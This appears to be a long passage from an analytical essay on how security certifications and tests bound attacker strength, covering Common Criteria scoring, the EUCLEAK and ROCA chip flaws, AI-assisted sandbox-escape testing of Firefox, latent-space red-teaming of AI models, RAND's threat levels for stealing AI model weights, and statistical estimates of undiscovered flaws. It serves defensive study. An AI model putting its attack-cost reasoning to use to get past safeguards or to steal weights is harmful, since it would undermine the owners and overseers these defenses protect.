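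Access can help testers learn about stronger attackers even if it supplies no new methods. If they assume that the attacker has already taken over one layer of the defense, their result doesn't depend on whether he used a flaw they know, a flaw they could never have found, or a bribe.

Mozilla applies this idea when testing its Firefox browser. Firefox runs the content of websites in a sandbox, a process with few rights, while a more privileged parent process controls the browser. An attacker generally needs one flaw to take over the sandboxed process and another to escape into the parent. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains how the company used AI models to look for ways to escape the sandbox. The models are allowed to change Firefox's source code, as long as the changed code runs only in the sandboxed process.

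Letting the tester alter the sandboxed process is fair because an attacker who has taken over that process can run any machine code there, and so could do everything the altered code does. The parent process stays exactly as users have it, so if the altered process can still make the parent misbehave, the flaw is in the parent and is real. In one escape, a special numerical value crossed from the sandboxed process to the parent, which could wrongly treat it as a pointer to an object. If the model could alter the parent too, it could create flaws that no user's browser contains. Mozilla has similar rules for outside researchers who report flaws for a reward.

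The logs of failed attempts were also useful. Researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behavior. Mozilla froze prototypes by default in the parent process instead of fixing the flaws one by one. It later saw the AI models try this route many times and fail because of the change. Such logs are better evidence than a report that lists no flaws, because they show what the testers tried and what stopped them, but this evidence covers only that route.

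Testers of AI models can similarly use a latent-space attack, which means changing the model's internal values directly instead of searching for a harmful input. Ordinary users can't do this. If the model still behaves well, the test may cover inputs that nobody thought to try. Casper and colleagues cite several studies of image-recognition models in which resistance to latent-space attacks was a good sign of resistance to attacks through inputs, but they describe the technique as still under development.

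All these methods are limited because the same testers must still test whatever defenses they haven't assumed broken. Mozilla's rule covers every possible way of taking over the sandboxed process, but testing of the parent process is still limited by the skill of the models and people attacking it. Testers can assume that more layers have failed, but they must leave at least one to test. An attacker may also avoid the layers altogether. The Soviet bugs picked up text at the typewriter, so even a perfect cipher machine further along would not have protected it.

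The German naval staff made an assumption of this kind in 1941, when they asked what the British could do with the Enigma machine from U-570. They underestimated what they had lost, because the British had also taken cipher documents from other ships. And when they judged how hard it would be to find the key, they didn't consider that the British might build machines to do it.

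## Certificates that name the attacker they cover

Some certification schemes state how strong an attacker a certified product should withstand. The best known is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The manufacturer chooses the attacker's strength in advance. An approved laboratory then studies and attacks the product, and a certification body, often a government agency, checks the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate. The product fails if the laboratory finds an attack that the chosen attacker could carry out.

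### Points for effort

The standard measures an attacker's strength as attack potential, a score for the effort an attack takes. Evaluators add up points for the five factors below, from Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022).

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 |
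| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited or unnecessary 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time includes the time needed to find the flaw, develop the attack and carry it out. A proficient person knows how products of this type behave, while an expert also understands the underlying algorithms and hardware, and the techniques for devising new attacks. The maker shares restricted information with other companies under a confidentiality agreement, keeps sensitive information within particular teams, and lets only a few individuals see critical information.

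The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many copies he needs. "Easy" means less than a day and fewer than ten copies, and "difficult" means at least a month or at least a hundred copies. An attacker can get specialized equipment without undue effort. Bespoke equipment is harder to get, because someone has to build it specially, its maker controls who may have it, or it is very expensive.

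The total puts the attack in one of five bands: Basic (0 to 9 points), Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more). The standard has five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At each level the product must resist every attack up to a certain band, and the evaluators search harder as the level rises. ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security* (2025), a specification from a European standards body, lists what the evaluators receive from the maker at each level.

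| Level | How the evaluators search | Attacker the product should resist | Fewest points a working attack may take |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | survey of public information | Basic | 10 |
| AVA_VAN.2 | unstructured search, with design documents | Basic | 10 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | focused search, with part of the source code or circuit design | Enhanced-Basic | 14 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | methodical search, with the source code or circuit design | Moderate | 20 |
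| AVA_VAN.5 | advanced methodical search, with the same material | High | 25 |

The names of the bands are easy to misread. Common Criteria gives the example of a product that is meant to meet AVA_VAN.5 but can be broken by an attack rated at 21 points. The product fails because that attack takes High potential, so the product resists attackers only up to Moderate.

A certificate at AVA_VAN.5 is therefore a claim that no attack on the product takes fewer than 25 points. The laboratory may know of a flaw and still pass the product, as long as exploiting the flaw takes 25 points or more.

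The claim also goes beyond what the evaluators test. Evaluators look for possible flaws, try to exploit them, and score the attacks that work. At the two lowest levels, they need to know only what appears in sources such as security mailing lists and vulnerability bulletins. From AVA_VAN.3 up, they also search conference papers and university theses. If every attack they find scores at least 25 points, they conclude that the product resists High attackers. But an attack can take an expert five months and still count as High, and a laboratory has only about three months to test a new smart-card chip. For attacks that take longer to find than the laboratory has, the certificate relies on the evaluators' judgment about where flaws are likely to be. Common Criteria also states that the points "are not mathematically proven".

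### The same attack with an AI system

Suppose an expert needs seven months to find a flaw in a firewall and turn it into a working attack. He uses public documents, an ordinary computer and a firewall he has bought, so the attack scores points only for time and expertise. The total is 25, just enough for the firewall to keep its AVA_VAN.5 rating. Now suppose an AI system can do much of the work. The last two columns below are hypothetical scores calculated from the published points, not a laboratory's ratings.

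| Factor | Expert working alone | Proficient person with an AI system | Layman with a better AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | seven months: 19 | two months: 7 | one week: 1 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | proficient: 3 | layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | public: 0 | public: 0 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0 | unlimited: 0 | unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | standard: 0 | standard: 0 |
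| Total | 25 | 10 | 1 |
| Highest level the firewall meets | AVA_VAN.5 | AVA_VAN.2 | none |

The firewall is identical in all three columns. Its rating falls because the equipment now supplies the expertise that the attacker used to need, and that equipment counts as standard if anyone can get it online. Common Criteria allows for something similar when it mentions free attack tools that take little expertise to use. This comparison shows what would happen to the certificate if an AI system could do seven months of an expert's work in a week, but not whether one can.

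If the AI system were available only to a few approved customers, evaluators could class it as bespoke equipment and add seven points. The second attack would then score 17, enough for AVA_VAN.3, and the third would score 8, still too few for any level. So the firewall's rating could depend on which customers an AI company accepts, and the firewall's maker has no control over that.

The points also suit human attackers better than machines. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) tells evaluators to divide the time a machine runs unattended by three, because a computer can work 24 hours a day and a person works eight. By that rule, an AI system that runs nonstop for 22 days has used just under a month. But running more copies at once can shorten an attack. If a thousand copies could share the seven months of work and finish within a day, the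 attack would score no points for time. The general rules class hundreds of linked computers as specialized equipment, so the whole attack might score four points.

A faster attacker can also carry out attacks that evaluators rule out as too slow. Common Criteria describes a system that changes its key every week, when an attack on the key takes two weeks. Evaluators exclude that attack instead of scoring it. An attacker who can do the same work in three days can finish before the key changes, and his attack would score only one point for time.

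### Separate tables for chips and boxes

The European Union's own certification scheme, EUCC, is based on the Common Criteria. ENISA publishes separate points for smart cards and for larger protected devices, such as smart meters and the tachographs that record truck drivers' driving time.

Under both sets of rules, evaluators separately score identification, the work of developing an attack, and exploitation, the work of repeating it on another copy of the product, then add the two scores. They assume that a different attacker carries out the exploitation, using complete instructions from the identification stage. ENISA calls this the worst case, since rival criminal gangs may not share their methods. The assumption is sensible for smart cards because an attack that takes months to invent may take an afternoon to repeat.

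"High" also means different things in different tables. To resist High attackers, a product must have no working attack below 25 points in the general table, 31 for smart cards, or 35 for protected devices. Since the points for each factor differ as well, buyers can't compare the totals directly.

EU law gives "high" another meaning. It calls a certificate "substantial" if it covers attackers with limited skills and resources, and "high" if it covers attackers with significant ones. ETSI puts AVA_VAN.3 in the "high" group, although it covers only Enhanced-Basic attackers. A buyer could easily take such a certificate to mean resistance to High attack potential, which is two bands above Enhanced-Basic.

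### A side channel in certified chips

In *EUCLEAK*, Roche, a co-founder of the security company NinjaLab, presented a way to copy security keys, small devices that people use to prove who they are when they log in. The affected devices, including the popular YubiKey 5, contain a chip made by the German company Infineon, which holds a secret key and uses it to sign messages by a method called ECDSA. Roche found a side channel, meaning that the chip leaks information through its physical behavior. By measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions as it signs, an attacker can work out the secret key and copy the device.

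The finders estimated that the flaw had been in Infineon's chips for more than 14 years. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024) quotes their paper, which estimates that the chips and the flawed part of the software library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations between 2010 and 2024. They also went through slightly fewer than 30 reviews to maintain existing certificates. Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks* describes all 80 evaluations as highest-level, but those of TPMs, the chips that guard keys inside computers, were at AVA_VAN.4, and the rest were at AVA_VAN.5.

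The 80 evaluations were far from 80 independent chances to find the flaw, because they concerned the same library and laboratories start from a common catalogue of attack types. The rules also discourage repeated work. When a company builds a product on a certified chip, ENISA tells evaluators to take the chip's properties from its earlier certification, and they may not use special test software to repeat that evaluation. This saves money, but later products can inherit a flaw the first laboratory missed.

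The attack was within the scope of the certificates, since the Common Criteria rules explicitly include side channels. Whether the named attacker could have carried it out depends on the attack's score. The estimate below is illustrative and not an official rating. It uses ENISA's draft points for smart cards, with lower and higher assumptions about time and skill.

| Factor | Lower estimate: developing + repeating | Higher estimate: developing + repeating |
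|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | over a month 5 + under a day 3 | over four months 6 + under a week 4 |
| Expertise | expert 5 + proficient 2 | several fields 7 + expert 4 |
| Knowledge of the chip | public 0 + 0 | public 0 + 0 |
| Number of samples | fewer than ten 0 + 0 | fewer than ten 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | specialized 3 + 4 | specialized 3 + 4 |
| Total | 22 | 28 |

Candid.Technology puts the cost of Roche's equipment at €11,000, just above ENISA's €10,000 limit for standard tools. The skill needed to repeat the attack is harder to judge. Kondziela's team at the security company NCC Group was asked to duplicate it in late 2024. His *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (2025) calls the work "particularly crafty", which favors the higher estimate of that skill.

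Even so, 28 is below the 31 points that AVA_VAN.5 requires. ENISA allows two more points if the attacker has to practice on a related product that is on public sale but isn't publicly known to be a substitute, but the total would still be only 30. On this estimate, the attack was within the range that the AVA_VAN.5 certificates cover, so those certificates were wrong. The TPM certificates are less clearly wrong, because AVA_VAN.4 requires only 25 points, which falls within the estimated range of 22 to 28.

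An AI system would probably make less difference here than with the firewall, because someone still has to get hold of the device and measure its emissions. If AI cut the development time to less than a week, and a proficient person could do the rest in a day, the score would be 16, including seven points for equipment.

According to the trade publication SC Media, Roche began reporting the flaw on 19 April 2024, and Infineon confirmed on 26 July that it had a tested fix for its library. But Candid.Technology calls the flaw unfixable in the affected YubiKeys, so owners can only replace them or accept the risk.

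NinjaLab had found a similar flaw in 2021, when it copied Google's Titan security key through a side channel in a chip made by NXP. Roche points out that this chip family had last received a Common Criteria certificate in 2015. Defenders of the scheme can argue that the certificate was out of date by 2021, but they can't say the same for Infineon's chips, which laboratories were still evaluating in 2024.

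### Weak keys and the limits of scope

Another flaw in an Infineon library is harder to classify. In October 2017, researchers led by a group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic published an attack called ROCA on keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA key is secure only if nobody can work out the two large prime numbers it was made from. Infineon's library chose primes with a special structure, which made key generation faster but left far fewer possible primes. An attacker who had only the public half of a key could recognize that it came from this library and, for common key lengths, calculate the secret half with a practical amount of computing. Chips with Common Criteria certificates contained the flawed library, and Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on roughly three-quarters of a million identity cards.

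ROCA was outside the certified bound if Infineon's method of choosing primes counts as part of the cryptographic algorithm. Common Criteria excludes attacks that rely on a weakness in such an algorithm, and requires evaluators to check only that the product carries out the algorithm correctly. On that reading, the chips did what they were supposed to do, and the attack relied on a weakness in the algorithm itself.

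But the same rules tell evaluators to question whether a product's random numbers are as unpredictable as its maker assumes. The small range of possible primes is very close to that problem, and RSA itself was not flawed. This is the stronger argument, though the wording of the rules allows both. Most cardholders would reasonably have expected a security chip's certificate to cover how the chip made its keys.

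ROCA also shows how publishing an attack can bring it inside the bound. Suppose that inventing it took experts more than six months and that the rented computers counted as specialized equipment. Before publication, the attack would have scored 29 in the general table, beyond what AVA_VAN.5 covers. Afterward, it would have scored 11 for a proficient person who needed a month to follow the paper.

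### Safes, nuclear plants and AI model weights

Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates safes by how many minutes they resist burglary with listed tools. The door of a TL-15 safe withstands 15 minutes of attack with common hand tools and portable electric tools. TL-30 means 30 minutes with a longer list of tools, TRTL ratings add cutting torches, and TXTL ratings add explosives. The testers count only the time they spend working on the safe, so a real burglary would take longer.

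An owner can use that number to plan. If guards reach the safe ten minutes after an alarm, a 15-minute rating leaves some margin. Common Criteria points are harder to plan with. The minutes are also measured, whereas chip evaluators have to estimate how much work an attack would take. But the rating covers only the listed tools. A TL-30 rating doesn't cover a burglar with a torch, and a faster drill invented next year could open the same safe in less time.

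The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design basis threat describes the attackers that a nuclear power plant must be able to defeat. They include a well-trained armed group that may have explosives, vehicles and help from an insider. The commission keeps the exact numbers and weapons secret. At least once every three years, a mock attack force tests each plant's guards.

The description leaves some attackers out on purpose. Under a separate rule, plant owners don't have to defend against attacks by an enemy of the United States, and in 2007 the commission decided not to add a deliberate airliner crash to the threat. The main reason is that private guards aren't supposed to fight a foreign army. This makes sense as policy, but it means the upper limit partly reflects whose job the defense is, not how strong an attacker might be. Defeating every mock attack shows nothing about how a plant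 would fare against the attackers left to the government. Because the details are secret, the public also can't check how demanding the mock attacks are.

RAND, an American research organization, took a similar approach to AI in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's controls. RAND defined five security levels by the attacker that each should be likely to stop:

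- SL1 covers amateurs.
- SL2 covers professional hackers who spend limited effort on the target.
- SL3 covers criminal groups and insiders.
- SL4 covers the ordinary operations of the most capable states.
- SL5 covers those states' top-priority operations, for which RAND imagined about a thousand people, several years and up to a billion dollars.

These levels are useful for stating a goal, but RAND based them on expert judgment about which measures should be enough. Adopting the measures for SL3 is therefore weaker evidence of a developer's security than withstanding a test attack by people with the skills SL3 is meant to stop. Such a test would be very hard to arrange for SL5, because few people outside intelligence services could carry out the attack.

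Developers' policies have also named attackers. The "ASL-3" security standard that Anthropic introduced for a model in May 2025 aimed to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights. It excluded sophisticated insiders and state programs that target the company with new methods. These exclusions make Anthropic's claim more honest but also much narrower, because the excluded attackers are among those with the most to gain from the weights. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework tied its recommended security to RAND's levels.

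### What the level is worth to a buyer

The main advantage of naming an attacker is that other people can check the claim. The certificates for Infineon's chips named one, so anyone can score the EUCLEAK attack and argue that the certificates were wrong. Nobody could do that for the medical devices in Böhme's account, because the certification scheme never specified how much risk was acceptable. Naming an attacker also makes results easier to compare. If one firewall meets AVA_VAN.2 and another meets AVA_VAN.4, the second has survived a harder search under the same point system, even if the exact gap between them is a matter of opinion.

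These benefits depend on buyers reading the limits, which sales material can make easy to miss. Roche quotes a product description in which Infineon's SLE 78 chip "enables certification levels up to Common Criteria EAL6+ (high)". EAL stands for evaluation assurance level, which mostly describes how thorough the evaluation is. A customer who sees a 6 and the word "high" learns very little about which attacks the laboratory considered, and may conclude that the chip is simply secure. This makes the evaluators' careful wording less useful, though it isn't their fault.

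A more serious objection is that the laboratory's ability limits what the level can show, because the score measures the difficulty of attacks that somebody has thought of. AVA_VAN.5 requires more source material and a more systematic search than AVA_VAN.3, so it should catch more flaws, but it can't supply a method that no evaluator knows. ENISA encourages laboratories to look for new attacks beyond its catalogue. It also lets the manufacturer challenge the laboratory's scoring, and the certification body decides if they can't agree. This is fair to manufacturers, but they have an obvious interest in a higher score, and nobody in the discussion represents the attacker.

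A laboratory that scores flaws one at a time may also miss how they combine. Common Criteria warns that several flaws that each seem hard to exploit may deserve a lower rating together, because one can make another easier to exploit.

Ratings also go out of date. ETSI warns that attacks become easier as people refine and share them, so a system that resists High attackers when it goes on sale may later resist only Basic ones. ENISA's rules partly account for this. Once a new type of attack is sufficiently established, the certification body sets a date after which evaluators stop giving points for the work of inventing it. ENISA also expects to revise its equipment lists as tools get cheaper and computers get faster. These changes affect only later evaluations, so a buyer with an old certificate won't see their effect unless someone evaluates the product again.

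Owners who worry about faster attackers could ask evaluators to rescore the attacks in a laboratory's records, as well as asking for the certificate's level. The records may include attacks that work but need more resources than the named attacker has, and evaluators could score these again with current tools, including AI systems. Any attacks that now fall below the threshold show which flaws to fix first. Rescoring would cost much less than a new evaluation, but it wouldn't help against an attacker with new methods, because the records don't include attacks that use them.

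## Estimating how many flaws remain undiscovered

A laboratory that certifies a product has to judge how many attacks its testers missed. Statistical methods can replace some of that judgment with a numerical estimate, extrapolated from what the testers found or from how long they searched without finding anything. The estimate depends on an assumption about how people search, which may not hold for a stronger attacker.

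### A run of clean tests

Suppose a program passes *n* random tests in a row, and each test has the same chance *p* of exposing a failure. The chance of passing all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* passed tests, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, because a program with a higher rate would fail at least once in 95% or more of such runs.

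So 3,000 clean trials put the failure rate below 0.1%. If the rate is 0.1%, an attacker who makes 10,000 tries has a 0.999^10,000 chance of never succeeding, or about 1 in 22,000. With 3,000 tries, the same number the testers made, he would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The rule of three also assumes the attacker picks inputs at random, as the testers did. Suppose a login page lets in anyone who types one particular string of 20 characters. Random tests will practically never hit that string, so the rule gives a correct bound on how often random input gets in, but an attacker who has read the code can type the string and get in on the first try.

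Safety engineers have the same trouble with rare failures, even without an attacker. Software that keeps an airliner in the air may be required to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 34 years. Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by running several separately written versions together, since they would rarely all fail at once. But this assumes the versions fail independently, and Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that checking the assumption would take as long as testing the whole system directly.

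Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees *t* hours without a failure should expect only an even chance of another *t* hours without one. The chance of *x* more hours without a failure is *t*/(*t* + *x*). If security testers find no flaws in 30 days, there is therefore a 50% chance that they would find none in another 30. An attacker who works 100 times as fast does 3,000 days of their work in 30 days, so the chance that he finds none is 30/3,030, or about 1%.

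Someone with good reasons to trust the design can legitimately start from a more optimistic view and end with a much higher figure. Most of the confidence then comes from those reasons, so the owner should examine them at least as carefully as the test.

### Two teams and their overlap

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two teams of testers. Suppose the first team finds 40 flaws in a program and the second, working separately, finds 30, including 20 that the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it presumably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about 10 remain. The general formula is *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*, where *N* is the estimated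 total, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of flaws each team found, and *m* is the number both found.

This assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a flaw the first team found than one the first team missed. In practice, flaws that are easy for one team to find tend to be easy for the other, which increases the overlap between their lists and makes the estimate too low.

The estimate can be far too low. Suppose two teams of equal skill separately spend 30 days testing the earlier system, which has 50 easy flaws, 30 slow ones and 20 hidden ones. On average, each team finds 48.4 flaws, and 45.2 of those are on both lists. The formula puts the total at 51.9. Since the teams have found 51.6 flaws between them, they would conclude that almost none are left, but 48 remain. Neither team finds any of the hidden flaws, and they find very few of the slow ones.

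Owners can reduce the error by choosing teams that work in different ways, such as one that reads the source code and another that runs a fuzzer. These teams will find fewer of the same flaws, so the estimate will be higher. It may be too high if the teams specialize in different kinds of flaw, but that error is acceptable to an owner preparing for a strong attacker. Whichever teams the owner chooses, the estimate will not include flaws that neither team can find.

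### Planted flaws

Another approach is to plant flaws in a program and see how many the testers find. If the owner plants *S* flaws and the testers find *s* of them along with *n* real ones, the estimated number of real flaws is *n* × *S* / *s*. Suppose they find 40 of 50 planted flaws and 20 real ones. They caught 80% of the planted flaws, so the 20 real ones should be about 80% of all the real flaws. That gives an estimate of 25 real flaws, five of them still undiscovered.

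The calculation works only if planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones, and they are probably easier to find. The person who plants them has to think of them first, so they belong to kinds that somebody already understands, while an attacker with a new method is looking for other kinds.

DARPA, the US defense research agency, planted flaws in widely used open-source programs for its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems to find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws, roughly four-fifths, and 18 real flaws that the organizers hadn't planted. If the systems found real flaws at the same rate as planted ones, those 18 would imply a total of 22 or 23 real flaws, with four or five still undiscovered.

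That number is unreliable because the real flaws had survived years of use and testing, so the ones still left are probably much harder to find than the ones the organizers planted. DARPA was scoring competitors, not estimating how many flaws remained, and the catch rate is useful for scoring. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found only 37% of the planted flaws. The two rounds used different programs, which makes their catch rates hard to compare, but an owner could give the same planted flaws to each new AI system and measure how much better it is at finding flaws of known kinds.

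### The chance that the next input shows something new

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing went wrong. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses much more of what happens during a test, by applying methods from ecology. In one survey that Böhme cites, 102 researchers needed 66 person-years to collect 129,494 insects and related animals of 6,144 species from about half a hectare of rain forest, and they then estimated how many species they had missed. Böhme treats each input that a fuzzer generates as a captured animal and each kind of program behavior, such as a particular path through the code, as a species.

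In Good-Turing estimation, the central formula, the chance that the next input will show a new behavior is about *f*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of inputs so far and *f*₁ is the number of behaviors that have appeared exactly once. This is because any input in the sample, if it had come last, would have shown something new only if no other input had produced the same behavior. That is true of exactly *f*₁ of the *n* inputs.

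Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs and seen 50 behaviors exactly once and 25 exactly twice. The chance that the next input reveals a new behavior is about 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000. If no input has exposed an error, the chance that the next one does is no higher than that, because an error would count as a new behavior. A related formula estimates the number of behaviors still unseen as *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers seen exactly once and exactly twice, which gives 50 here. Böhme's formulas for extending the run predict that another million inputs would reveal about 32 of those 50 and reduce the chance of seeing something new on the next input to about 1 in 54,000.

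A tester can therefore use the estimates to decide whether another week of testing is worth the money. The company that tested medical devices had to rely on experience. In what he called a preliminary study, Böhme checked the estimates by running a popular fuzzer called AFL on six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months. He found them reasonably accurate, even though AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that proved interesting, so its inputs aren't independent samples.

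Even if the estimate is exactly right, an attacker who can test inputs quickly may still find a flaw. Böhme imagines a client who will accept at most a 1 in 100 million chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability. At the time, Google's public fuzzing service was running about 10 trillion inputs a day on more than 50 projects, an average of up to about 200 billion per project. At that rate, a flaw right at the client's limit would turn up about 2,000 times a day.

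The estimate doesn't cover attackers who use different methods. Böhme's hypothesis is about undiscovered behaviors "within the fuzzer's search space", so at best the result covers an attacker whose fuzzer is no more powerful than the tester's. Suppose a program rejects any file that doesn't start with the right eight-byte code. A fuzzer that produces random files has about one chance in 18 billion billion of getting past that check with each file. After a million inputs, it has triggered one behavior, rejection, a million times. No behavior has appeared exactly once, so the formula puts the chance of finding anything new at zero. This is practically correct for that fuzzer, but an attacker who knows the code can put it at the start of every file and test the rest of the program.

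The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, in the system with 100 flaws. If the tester's tool can find the same flaw repeatedly, as a fuzzer does, the formula for unseen species estimates that about three flaws remain after 30 days, when the true number is nearly 52. Both this formula and capture-recapture estimate fairly well what the same tester would find in a few more weeks, but their estimates leave out most of the slow flaws and all of the hidden ones.

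### A million rare bugs

The attacker doesn't have to be stronger than the testers if there are many flaws and each is hard to find. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson (2020) updates his example of a million bugs that each take a billion hours to find on average. The update fixes an inconsistency in the 2001 figures by letting the attacker, Ahmed, test for 10,000 hours a year and the defender, Brian, for 100 million.

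There are a million bugs. In a year, Ahmed has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding any given one, so he finds about 10. Brian has roughly a 1 in 10 chance of finding each, so he finds about 100,000. There is therefore a 10% chance that Brian has found any particular one of Ahmed's bugs, and a one in ten billion chance that he has found all ten. To have an even chance of finding all ten, Brian would need 2.7 billion hours, or 27 years at his current rate, and Ahmed would find about ten more every year.

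Capture-recapture would work well here. Brian could split his staff into two equal teams, each of which would find about 50,000 bugs in a year, with about 2,500 in common. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of 50,000 × 50,000 / 2,500, or one million bugs, which is correct. The estimate is right because every bug in the example is equally hard to find. When some flaws are easier to find than others, a large overlap may only mean that both teams found the easy ones. A small overlap between two good teams is still a reliable sign that many flaws remain undiscovered.

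Real bugs are neither equally hard to find nor independent of each other. Anderson noted in 2001 that a better compiler can block a whole class of them at once, but he later added that the industry spent years on one such repair and never quite finished it.

When some bugs are much rarer than others, the failure rate after testing for a time *t* tends to be about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* gives the example of a tester who finds a bug that appears about every ten minutes, then one that appears about every 42 minutes, and so on. After a million hours, the testers should have found most of the bugs that appear more often than once in a million hours. A study of IBM's mainframe operating systems found the *K*/*t* pattern in 1985, and later studies confirmed it. Doubling the testing time only halves the failure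 rate, whereas if the program had a single bug, the chance of missing it would shrink exponentially with more testing. This is why safety engineers say that you have to test for a million hours to get a million hours between failures.

Under this law, an attacker who does 100 hours of the testers' work in one hour finds failures at a rate of 100*K*/*t*, so the owner needs 100 times as much testing to reduce that to the testers' current rate of *K*/*t*. Access to the source code doesn't change this if both sides get it. Anderson shows that when bugs become harder for both sides to find, the testers remove fewer of them but the attackers find the remaining ones more slowly, and the two effects cancel out.

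No such multiplier exists for an attacker with different methods. Anderson warns that a tester's results give virtually no information about how a program will perform in another environment. He compares testing to natural selection, in which rabbits hunted by snakes become more alert but no faster, so the population still has slow rabbits when foxes arrive. Similarly, testing removes only the bugs that the testers' inputs trigger. After one person has tested a program until it seems very reliable, a new tester often finds several bugs quickly. Changing testers is therefore a good idea, and an easy way to check how informative the first tester's clean result was.

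### What happened to real flaws

Nobody knows how many flaws a large program has, but researchers can track the ones people report. *Milk or Wine*, a 2006 paper by Ozment and Schechter, examined OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. People reported 140 flaws in it over seven and a half years, and 87 of those were present in the first version studied, released in May 1998. Half of the 87 went unreported for at least 2.6 years, even though the developers had extensively audited the system's security before that version.

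Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, one of which fitted the data acceptably. By its estimate, people had found 67.6% of the original flaws, which would put the total at about 129, with 42 still undiscovered. The estimated time between reports rose from about 20 days at the start of the period to about 42 days by the end.

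These figures depend on the people searching as well as on the software. Reports would also become rarer if half of those people lost interest, and Ozment and Schechter say they had no data on how many people were looking, for how long or with what skill. They often had to count a bundle of repairs as a single flaw, which may make the supply of flaws seem to run out faster than it did. The estimate of 42 remaining flaws is best understood as the number the same community would find if it kept searching in the same way.

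Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, earlier could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate. Ozment and Schechter objected that his database didn't reliably record when each flaw was introduced. Later evidence supports Ozment and Schechter. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. They found that both became less vulnerable over time, although today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones did.

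Public reports leave out the flaws that attackers keep to themselves. In 2017 RAND published a study of more than 200 exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) for flaws unknown to the software's makers. One of its researchers reported in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017) that an average of 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure, and that outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws in a given year. The Intercept (2017) reported that a quarter of the exploits lasted a decade or more and another quarter lasted less than 18 months.

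RAND found that severe flaws didn't come to light sooner than minor ones, nor did flaws in more widely available programs. Owners therefore can't assume that the dangerous flaws are found first.

The 5.7% also works as a capture-recapture estimate. If RAND's flaws were typical of those that a skilled private group can exploit, everyone else combined was finding about one in 18 of them each year. At a constant rate, they would take about 12 years to find half. RAND cautions that the rate depends on the length of the interval used, so projections over many years are rough.

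*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured rediscovery among more than 2,600 flaws reported to software makers and found higher rates. It also cites Ozment's study of Microsoft's security bulletins.

| Flaws | What counts as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's secret flaws | outsiders find the flaw within a year | 5.7% |
| Microsoft bulletins, 2002–2004 | Microsoft credits more than one finder | just under 8% |
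| Chrome, 2009–2017 | a second party reports the same flaw | 10.8% |
| Firefox | a second party reports the same flaw | 14% |
| Android, 2016–2017 | a second party reports the same flaw | 21.9% |
| All flaws in *Taking Stock* | a second party reports the same flaw | 12.7% |

The first version of *Taking Stock*, in July 2017, had higher rates for Chrome and Firefox. The blog Cybersecpolitics (2017) objected that people who look for vulnerabilities would find RAND's low figure consistent with their experience, but a figure of 20% would make them suspect the data. Its author checked the published Chrome data and said it didn't support the paper's claims. The criticism was at least partly right. In October Herr and colleagues explained that many of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's own automatic testing or from one person reporting the same flaw several times. Removing these duplicates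 and rechecking Firefox lowered both rates by about three percentage points.

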